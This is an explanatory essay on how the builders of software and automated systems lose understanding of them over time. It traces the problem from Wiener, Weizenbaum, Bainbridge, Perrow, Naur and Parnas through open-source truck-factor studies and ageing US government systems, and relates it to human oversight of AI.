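# How builders lose understanding of the complex systems they create, and what this implies for overseeing AI

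## What it means to understand and control a system one has built

The builders of a complex system can lose the ability to explain how it works, and sometimes they never had it. Programmers began warning of this around 1960, and the same problem has since appeared in business software, automated trading and machine learning. It has become more pressing as AI developers train models whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand, and let those models write much of the developers' own code.

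An everyday assumption points the other way: whoever builds a system understands it and can therefore control it. Some of the confidence that AI developers will be able to oversee their future systems rests on it. Spelled out, the assumption is a chain of three claims:

- The builder understands the system.
- That understanding lasts while the system grows and staff come and go.
- Understanding the system gives the builder control over it.

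A team can understand its program well at release and lose that knowledge over the next ten years as it adds code and members resign. Another team can keep its knowledge and still be unable to act on it because the program runs on a customer's machines. The claim about control is also only that understanding is sufficient for control, not that it is necessary, so evidence that builders no longer understand a system is not by itself evidence that they have lost control of it.

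### Comprehension, control and oversight

Comprehension is the ability to explain why a system behaves as it does, predict what it will do in new conditions, and change it with foreseeable results. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, reported that hardly any experiment on how programmers read code defined comprehension. Most experimenters treated it as whatever their tasks measured, and the few studies that compared common measures mostly found no correlation between them.

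In the 1980s, as Wyrich recounts, David Littman and colleagues distinguished between weak and strong mental models of a program. A programmer with a weak model knows what each part does, while one with a strong model also knows how the parts act on one another while the program runs. Programmers who systematically traced how data moved between routines did better at modifying a program than those who read only the parts they thought they needed.

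In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) judge a developer's comprehension relative to the task at hand. Guaranteeing that a payment never goes out twice takes far more understanding than changing the colour of a button. The assumption that builders understand their systems is therefore best read as meaning that they understand enough for the work they have to do, not that they know everything. However, builders' own assessments of their understanding are weak evidence. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002, found that people overrate their grasp of how things work, but did not find the same effect for facts or procedures. A builder could be right about knowing how to run a system but wrong about being able to explain it.

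Control is the ability to stop, limit, correct or redirect a system, whether or not anyone understands it. Engineers usually use the word in a similar sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes control as regulating a running system so that it reaches a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop in which someone or something monitors the system and intervenes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Neither description requires people to be able to explain the system.

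Understanding a system and controlling it are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the other. A householder whose kitchen lights flicker can switch off the power at the main breaker without knowing why they flicker. A brake engineer riding a bus as a passenger may know why the brakes are fading on a long descent, how they will behave on the next bend and which part needs replacing, but cannot do anything about it.

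A householder who flips the breaker without understanding the fault cuts power to everything in the house, including the freezer, and is no closer to fixing the wiring. Stopping or capping a system requires the least understanding, which is why external limits (safeguards that bound or halt a system from outside, such as trading halts and spending caps) can work on systems that nobody can explain. Correcting a system usually requires more, because the person has to know what to correct. Even a stop switch is of little use unless somebody notices in time that something is wrong.

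Oversight means people checking what an AI system does and being able to act on what they find. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes oversight in its definition of control, along with changing or stopping what a system does, but the two are worth distinguishing because oversight also requires some understanding. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan does both. To intervene, they argue, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough causal influence to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter account, in which an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, being in a position to know what is going on), self-control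 and fitting intentions.

Oversight can fail because overseers lack control or because they lack understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no means of preventing it. An overseer may also have full authority but be unable to follow what they are approving. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless". That seems right, because approval is supposed to express a judgement of the work. Some control is still possible without comprehension, since a manager who cannot read a program can still cap what it spends.

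### Three ways comprehension can be missing

Sometimes people understood a system and lost that understanding, because programmers leave and those who stay forget. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that most people have to study code they wrote a year ago to remember why they wrote it that way, and that some parts of a system are understood by only one person, which becomes a problem when that person moves on. Much of what is lost is what the computer scientist Peter Naur called a program's theory, which was never fully recorded in the code or documents. Teams can recover some of it through former staff, old documents and patient study. The reasons for past decisions are the hardest part to recover. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, advises teams to record their reasons when they make a decision, because reconstructing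 them later can be impossible.

In other cases, different people understand different parts of a system and nobody understands all of it, which is normal for large software. Storey notes that software development has never required any one person to understand an entire system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) adds that a gap in one person's knowledge need not be a problem as long as a colleague can fill it. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies likewise require each key aspect of a piece of work to have a responsible person who understands it, but no single person has to answer for all of it. Divided understanding becomes a problem when a failure arises where one group's part meets another's and neither group has studied how the parts interact. The problem is worse if the groups work for rival firms and cannot see each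 other's designs.

The remaining possibility is that nobody ever understood the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes machine-learning models as ones that "learn from data without being explicitly programmed". Developers write the training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some capabilities that emerge this way are, by the report's definition, hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". Bodkin and colleagues accept this in their audit design. They would expect AI researchers to explain the architecture and code of their own projects in depth, but to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour only as far as the industry at large understands them. The same problem can now occur with ordinary code. Oertel and colleagues point out that developers may not understand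 code they have only just produced with a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, so there may be nobody who can explain it.

People once understood decades-old business software but have since lost that understanding. The same happened at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 2012 to code it had stopped using. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a market failure that no single firm had designed, understanding was scattered in pieces. Nobody has ever understood trained language models or some of the code they write.

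### Why the source code is not enough

Source code is the human-readable instructions that define how a program operates. For an ordinary program, the code, the inputs and the machine together determine what the program will do. But a builder who has all the code still has to work that out, and the work required can grow far faster than the code.

Take a program with 30 independent settings, each either on or off. The lines of code that read them might fit on one page. The number of possible configurations is 2 multiplied by itself 30 times:

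2^30 = 1,073,741,824

A tester who checked one configuration every second, day and night, would take about 34 years to check 1.07 billion configurations. Each additional on/off setting doubles that time. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) uses an example with 34 switches, which give 17 billion configurations and would take more than 540 years to check at the same pace.

Software failures usually depend on only a few settings, so testers can aim to cover every small combination of settings and leave most full configurations untried. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied what had triggered real software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of them, and all or nearly all involved no more than six. A two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is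 zero and volume is below 2.2. With 10 switches, there are 120 groups of three, each with 8 on/off patterns, which makes 960 patterns in total. In the SBA Research tutorial, 13 well-chosen tests cover all 960.

So large numbers alone do not make a program unmanageable. But the method depends on a regularity in past failures, and NIST says it cannot guarantee finding every defect. It also does not provide an understanding of the program, because a tester who sees a correct output knows that the program worked in that case but may not know why.

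### Modules and hidden dependencies

Another way to shrink the problem is to build the system so that people can study it one piece, or module, at a time. Suppose the 30 settings fall into three modules of 10, and no setting affects anything outside its own module. The tester can then check each module alone:

3 × 2^10 = 3,072 configurations

At one per second, the 3,072 checks take 51 minutes. Testing can be this short only if the modules are separate. If two of them affect each other, the tester has to check those two together, and the count rises to 2^20 + 2^10, about 1.05 million, which takes 12 days. If all three interact, testing takes 34 years again. It is worse if the tester does not know that the modules interact, because all 3,072 checks can pass and still miss the fault.

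Whether modules are separate depends on how the designer divides the system. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this with a small indexing program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be produced by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The conventional design had one module for each processing step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) and a master control module to run them in order. Every module relied on the exact format in which the program stored the lines in memory, so a programmer who changed the format had to change every module. To understand the output module, a reader had to know something about the three modules that ran before it. Parnas wrote that such a system "will only be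 comprehensible as a whole".

In Parnas's alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others. One module stored the lines, and the others retrieved characters through it without depending on where or how they were stored, so a programmer could change the storage format in one place. Parnas judged that readers could understand this version one module at a time, though he called the judgement subjective and ran no experiment. He also noted that the two designs might produce identical machine code. They would then differ only in how much people had to learn to work on the program.

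Even careful designers miss hidden dependencies. Parnas later found that his own improved version specified the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, which no other module needed, and he called this a design error. It was harmless in a classroom exercise, but in a system that many people extend over decades, someone will eventually write code that relies on such a detail, and the next person to change the detail will have no warning.

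Technical debt is the future burden of design shortcuts that make software harder to understand and change. The programmer Ward Cunningham proposed the metaphor in 1992. *Managing Technical Debt* describes the "interest" as the time that everyone who later works with the system loses to bugs, slowness and puzzling behaviour.

Cognitive debt, also called comprehension debt, is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. This is close to the working definition that Tavantzis and colleagues use. The gap is in people's heads rather than in the code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) points out that it therefore stays invisible until a task requires more understanding than the team has.

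Storey saw students confuse the two in an entrepreneurship course she taught, where teams spent a semester building software products. By the eighth week, one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code and hurried shortcuts. When Storey went through the project with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

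## 1960 to 1985: the first warnings about programs their authors could not follow

Storey's students no longer understood their own product after eight weeks. Writers on computing and automation had been warning since about 1960 that this happens to professionals too. They gave different reasons, and some of their arguments have held up better than others.

### Machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). Many people took this belief to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, too late for criticism to prevent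 any damage.

His main example was a checkers-playing program. In the simplest kind, the programmer assigns weights to several factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and the program makes whichever move scores highest. A learning version stops from time to time to review the record of past games, calculates which weights correspond best to winning, and continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

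Wiener overstated the case when he concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The programmer had chosen the factors and could still switch the machine off, but he had lost some of his understanding of the program and could no longer foresee its tactics. Later in the article, Wiener wrote more carefully that these techniques take from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

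Wiener then explained how a loss of understanding could become a loss of control. To avert a disaster, people need an action that would work, and they need to know in time to take it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner if he learns only from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

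The factory owner may fully understand his machinery, and his off switch works, but he lacks timely information about sales. A cap on unsold stock would have saved him. Wiener's problem is much harder when nobody has foreseen what could go wrong, because nobody then knows what to cap. Wiener advised people who cannot intervene once a machine has started to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

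Wiener also invoked the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Sabl, in *False Frankensteins*, calls that fear "completely backwards", because computers perform exactly the steps that people command. But a program can carry out every step as written without its author knowing where the steps will lead. The checkers program beat its author while following the rule he wrote for adjusting its weights.

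### Programs patched by many hands

The checkers program surprised the one programmer who wrote it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was more concerned about programs with dozens of authors. He gave them a chapter in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but he had already made the core of the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972). There he began with two programs that he thought were in good order: Dendral, for chemistry, and Mathlab, for applied mathematics. Both were based on explicit theories, so a user who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer was, bugs aside, disagreeing with the mathematics behind it.

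Weizenbaum wrote that governments and armed forces relied on programs with no theory behind them, including the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. These programs were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that teams had strung together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no individual or small group could understand it any longer. Organisations then made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could change those rules because any substantial modification was likely to break the whole system. He thought that some compilers and operating systems had already reached this point. Nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but they could not be scrapped because too many people depended on them.

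In 1967, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described how several programmers develop one program, each testing it on their own examples and inserting changes independently. As the program grows, a programmer loses track of the details and begins to "hope instead of know" what it will do. Minsky answered the common claim that a program only does what its programmer told it to do by saying that there isn't any one programmer. Weizenbaum quoted Minsky in his book, and Rosenberg (1980) reproduced the passage in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised.

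A program with a single author may be no easier to understand. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (Weizenbaum, 1976), an extract from the same book, describes programmers who write large undocumented programs whose structure only they, "if anyone", understand. Weizenbaum (1975) had earlier written that the parts of such a program interact almost by chance, so some part collapses each time the author modifies the program.

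Rosenberg quotes Weizenbaum as arguing in 1979 that even a huge system can be comprehensible if it models a robust theory, as Dendral did. Like Oertel and colleagues, Rosenberg judged comprehension relative to the task, so an airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it.

Weizenbaum gave no measurements, and his claim that these systems had become immune to change was too strong. IBM kept issuing new releases of OS/360, the operating system for its large computers. Meir Lehman and László Belady studied those releases at IBM, and Lehman later formulated what he called laws of software evolution. One holds that a program serving some real-world activity becomes "progressively less satisfactory" unless people continually adapt it, in the 1996 wording recorded in study notes titled *Laws of Software Evolution*. Another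 holds that as people keep changing a program, its complexity, "reflecting deteriorating structure", increases unless they work to maintain or reduce that complexity, according to the version in a blog post also titled *Laws of Software Evolution*.

Under the two laws, a program becomes less useful if its owner leaves it alone, but adapting it makes it harder to adapt next time unless the owner also pays for tidying that adds no new features. Lehman expected this to continue until replacing the system became cheaper than changing it again. He therefore described a growing expense that an owner could choose to meet, whereas Weizenbaum described a threshold that nobody could cross back over. Lehman's proviso about maintenance makes the law hard to refute, since anyone can explain a program that stays simple by supposing that somebody did enough tidying. The law is also about the program's structure,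 not directly about how much its programmers know.

### Operators who lose the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who run automated plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Usually this means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Her argument would hold even if the designers understood their system completely.

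Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. He then has to take over when something is probably wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

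Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and considers more factors, the operator also cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the computer may be there because human judgement was not good enough.

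The operator's task of monitoring automation was impossible as designed, and Bainbridge proposed ways to change it. Operators could control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on simulators. Designers could make automatic systems fail in obvious ways, and have the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace that an operator could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. Where shutting down was simple and inexpensive, it should happen automatically, as an external limit. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

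She acknowledged that training was limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow examined such faults in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Several small failures had combined there in a way that the operators could not understand at the time. Perrow classified systems by two variables. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

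| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Low interactive complexity** | Most assembly-line manufacturing | Dams |
| **High interactive complexity** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

A university is full of unplanned interactions, but its staff have time to work out what caused a timetable mix-up, while the operators of a nuclear plant may not have time to work out what went wrong. Perrow called accidents in systems like nuclear plants "normal" because he thought they followed from the design, not because they were frequent. Adding a safety device could even make matters worse, because it was one more part for the others to interact with.

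Perrow's two variables combine Parnas's hidden dependencies with Wiener's shortage of time. They are hard to measure, and Perrow placed systems on his chart largely by judgement. Researchers at Berkeley later studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are both complex and tightly coupled, and found crews that had worked for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training and a habit of letting whoever was closest to a problem act on it. A system's owners can therefore use its position on the chart to predict what kind of failure to expect, but not how often.

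### Naur and the theory in programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) gave the fullest account of what a team loses when its members leave. He argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the code and documents are secondary. He based this on two cases he had seen himself or heard about from people directly involved. Researchers have recently revived his idea to discuss code written by AI.

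In one case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Instead, it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and with their help group B got the compiler it wanted.

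Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's site. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Other groups, which ran the system at particular sites, had documentation and full guidance from the producer but regularly hit problems because they had not adequately understood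 the documentation. The producer's programmers could easily resolve these problems.

Naur called what the experts had a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Knowing that force equals mass times acceleration does not give a student Newton's theory of mechanics. The student must also recognise that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and see where else it might apply. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that, for Naur, go beyond anything in the documents:

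- explain how each part of the program relates to the activity in the world that it supports
- explain why each part is the way it is
- respond constructively to a request for a change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does

A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can point to the code that handles a mid-month pay rise and explain why it rounds as it does. Asked to add parental leave, she notices that it works much like sick leave, which the program already covers, and builds on that code. A programmer without the theory might write a separate patch that pays the right amounts. Both versions could pass the same tests, but Naur thought only someone with the theory could tell that the first fits the design and the second damages it. For the same reason, he rejected the hope that changing software would be cheap because editing text is easy.

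Naur described programs as living, dying and being revived. A program is alive while a team that has its theory remains in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and its owner can still switch it off. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

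To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's supervision. Naur therefore objected to managers who treated programmers as replaceable parts. He criticised a study of changes to a large commercial system with 500 programmers because it traced which modules each change affected but never suggested that the programmers' backgrounds, such as how long they had worked on the system, might matter.

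### Whether a new team can rebuild a lost theory

Naur's cases do not establish his claim that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". In the compiler case, the documents discussed the facilities that group B overlooked, but group B did not recognise that they applied to the problem at hand. That is good evidence that reading is a poor way to acquire a theory, but group B might have managed with more time or better-organised documents. The compiler's later decay is ambiguous evidence too. Lehman's law predicts the same decay for any program that people keep changing without tidying, and Naur described no similar compiler that its original authors had maintained for ten years.

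Naur also argued from principle that documents alone cannot pass on the theory. To change a program well, a programmer has to see which of its existing facilities a new demand resembles. He held that nobody can reduce this kind of similarity to written criteria, any more than they can for human faces or the taste of wine.

But a reader can acquire an ability that no document contains. Physics students learn to recognise new situations where Newton's laws apply by working through problems, even though no textbook can list them all. Similarly, a new programmer can learn by running the program, changing a line, seeing what breaks and asking the users what they expected. Naur could rightly reply that this is no longer rebuilding the theory from documentation alone, but his claim would then apply only to a team that did nothing but read.

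Naur himself nearly conceded this. In the same passage he wrote that an entirely dead program will rarely need reviving, because the new team will almost always know something of the original theory. He also called revival "at best costly" and warned that the revived theory might differ from the original and conflict with the code.

*A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"* (Wyssusek, 2007) is sympathetic to Naur but softens his claim. Wyssusek argued that a new team is unlikely to develop a theory identical to the original one, because every team interprets a program against its own background. If everything worth knowing about a program were general, codified knowledge, he argued, a new team would have no difficulty recreating the theory unless somebody had made an error. But Naur's account also includes technical know-how and practical judgement,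 which people acquire through practice.

"Unlikely to be identical" is much easier to defend than "strictly impossible", but it is also less alarming, since a new team only needs a theory good enough for the work ahead. Wyssusek also argued that end users need a theory of a program to use it. If so, users keep part of the theory when the programmers leave. Payroll clerks, for example, still know what their program is for and which odd cases it has to handle, although they probably cannot say why the code handles them as it does.

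Whether revival is "impossible" or only "costly" matters in practice. If it is impossible, a company whose programmers have all left owns software that nobody can ever again change with confidence. If it is costly, the company can compare the price with that of a replacement. Naur recommended discarding the old code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than revival and possibly less, though he gave no figures. A rewrite risks losing whatever the old code does correctly for reasons that nobody remembers.

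The evidence suggests that recovering an understanding of a program is costly rather than impossible. Some open-source projects, for example, have carried on after losing their main developers. But an owner may decide that recovery is too expensive and keep running a program that nobody understands.

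## 1990s to 2026: old software that nobody fully understands

Companies and governments run many legacy systems that nobody fully understands. A legacy system is old software still in use after most of its original builders have left. These systems pay benefits, keep tax accounts and help direct aircraft, and most of them usually work.

Parnas (1994) argued in *Software Aging* that software gets worse for its owners in two ways. He expected computer scientists to object that a program is a mathematical object, so it cannot decay, and if it is correct today it will be correct in a hundred years. He agreed, but thought this was beside the point. He called one of the two ways "lack of movement", where the owner leaves a program alone while users come to expect more. His first software product, from 1960, would still have done its job perfectly if he could have found a Bendix computer to run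 it on, but nobody would have used it.

He called the other "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who do not understand the original design. A designer usually starts from a simple concept, and programmers who know it can find the parts of the program that a change affects. Programmers who do not know the concept make changes that contradict it, so anyone who later wants to understand the program has to learn both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, Parnas wrote, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. A firm could therefore lose its understanding of the product even if all the original designers stayed.

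Parnas based his talk on experience rather than data. For example, he had heard of older products with more than 2,000 known but unrepaired bugs. His two causes closely match Lehman's two laws, but Parnas also explained how the structure decays.

### How a program outlives what people know about it

Suppose six programmers at a state agency wrote a program in 1975 to pay a disability benefit. By 1990, five of them have retired or changed jobs. The payments still go out, so the agency sees no sign that it has lost anything and no obvious reason to spend money replacing what the five knew.

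The documents do not supply the missing understanding. Parnas observed that maintainers feel they have no time to update documentation, so it becomes less accurate with every change, and the next maintainer has more reason to ignore it. Where a contract required documents, a firm might hire a technical writer who did not understand the system. Some project teams kept official documents for the customer and informal notes for their own use.

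Meanwhile, the legislature keeps amending the benefit. Existing code is hard to modify when nobody understands it well, so the easiest way to add a feature is to write new code beside the old. By 1998, the program checks a claimant's age in four places, and a programmer who has to raise the age limit must find all four. Programmers also leave code that looks unused in place, because they aren't sure it is unused. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 began with old code that the company had left in its system.

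Other programs also come to depend on things that this one does only by accident. The 1975 version listed payments in order of claim number because its input tape was in that order. No document guaranteed the order, but a bank wrote a program that relies on it. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour they can observe, a pattern engineers call Hyrum's law after the Google programmer Hyrum Wright. If a programmer at the agency speeds up the payment program and the order changes, the bank's program fails even though she has broken no written rule.

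After one such failure, the agency's managers allow only the changes that the law requires. The precaution is reasonable, but programmers learn a system largely by changing it, so the managers have also stopped training new ones. The last of the six retires in 2005. The program is now dead in Naur's sense, though it still issues payments every week.

### How few people a project depends on

Researchers measure this kind of dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers a project could lose (to a passing truck, say) before it is in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their method uses the record of changes to score how well each developer knows each file:

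score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and A is the number of changes other people have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, and stops when fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

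The truck factor was one for 45 of the projects (34%) and two for another 42 (31%). Linux's was 57.

The score is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Suppose Ana creates a file, changes it five times and then leaves it to Ben. The formula treats Ana as an author until Ben has made 19 changes, even if that takes him ten years and she has forgotten the file by then. One developer told the researchers that people who return to very old code, including whoever wrote it, have to read it "with essentially fresh eyes". AI can add to the error, because a developer who submits code that a model wrote may get credit for knowing it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses a variant of the same method to study that effect.

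Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the method had identified. The answer was yes for 24 projects, partly for 6, no for 27 and unclear for 5. Most of the developers who said no said somebody else could take over. Developers most often mentioned documentation as protection against such a loss, in 36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community. These answers fit poorly with Naur's low opinion of documents, but they show only what developers believed would help, not whether it does.

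In a sizeable minority of cases, someone new takes over after a project's core developers leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all their core developers. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new core developers stepped in, usually just one. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. About 90% had lost their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer.

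Popularity probably explains part of the difference between 16% and 90%, but the two teams also counted departures differently. The earlier team counted a developer as having left only if the project was still receiving changes at least a year after that person's last one. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had been inactive for a year, which would include people who had finished writing a small program.

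Nobody may have wanted to revive the programs that did not survive, so neither survival rate measures how often attempts to revive a program succeeded. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over an abandoned project. The main barriers they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official copy, rather than difficulty understanding the code. That supports the view that recovery is difficult but possible. However, the survey left out anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code, and most of the 33 were working on software they already used. An agency with a private payment system has no such pool of interested users who can read the code.

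### Repairing and replacing government systems

In the late 1990s, governments and companies had to change their old programs whether or not anyone understood them. Many programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from a current year of 00 would calculate a 40-year-old's age as minus 60. Organisations had to list their systems, find every place where the code handled dates, fix the code and test the result. The US Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion, and federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion.

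Only minor failures occurred in the new year. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent far less and also had little trouble, so some of the work was probably unnecessary. Even so, the repairs showed that programmers can safely change code whose authors have gone if they have enough money, a fixed deadline and a narrow question. They had to find where a pension program used dates, but they didn't need to know why it calculated pensions as it did.

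Many programmers chose a cheap repair called windowing, in which the program reads two-digit years below a cut-off as 20xx and the rest as 19xx. This works for a while, but with a cut-off of 30, the program will read 2030 as 1930. The repair also gives the next programmer one more exception to learn.

Replacing a whole system has proved harder. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. Much of its code is in assembly language, which is slow to read because it spells out operations one machine instruction at a time. The IRS spent more than $3 billion on a modernisation programme that it largely abandoned in the 1990s. It then built a replacement database, which handled its first simple returns in 2004, but later stopped extending it and started again with the CADE 2 project. Since 2012, that project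 has let the IRS update accounts daily instead of weekly, but the old file stayed in service.

A replacement has to reproduce decades of tax rules and special cases, and the old code may be the only complete record of how the agency applies them. The builders of the new system therefore have to understand the old code, even though the lack of that understanding is what made the old system a problem. As of 2025, the IRS had no plan with specific dates for modernising one of its critical systems, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, which draws on a federal audit. Officials were still looking for a cost-effective way to do it.

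The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 65 legacy systems in 2019 and picked the 10 most in need of modernisation. FedScoop reported that by 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, and that the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified 11 critical systems and found that the agencies responsible for eight of them had not fully documented their modernisation plans. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*.

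Air traffic control is in a similar position. GAO assessed the 17 most critical at-risk systems, 13 of which were more than 20 years old (Claims Journal, 2024). No modernisation was due to finish before 2030, and four had no completion date. Replacement projects can also fail, which GAO warned would prolong the life of an increasingly vulnerable and obsolete system (MeriTalk).

A system's age and programming language are only indirect evidence of how well people understand it, since a good team may know a 40-year-old system thoroughly. Spending figures are also indirect evidence. In a podcast about its review, GAO (2025) said the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. But existing systems include recent ones, and any system costs money to run.

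### What kept old systems working, and what changed in 2020

The IRS has used the same file to collect taxes for about 60 years, so a system can evidently stay useful long after its builders have gone. One reason is that a program that does similar calculations on similar records every year keeps taking the same paths through its code, and over time its users report most of the faults on those paths. The remaining faults are in combinations of conditions that rarely occur.

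Slow change also helps. When a legislature amends a benefit months before the new rule takes effect, programmers have time to test the change on old records and compare the results. If the program still gets something wrong, a clerk can correct the payment or take a claim on paper, so there is what Perrow calls slack between the steps.

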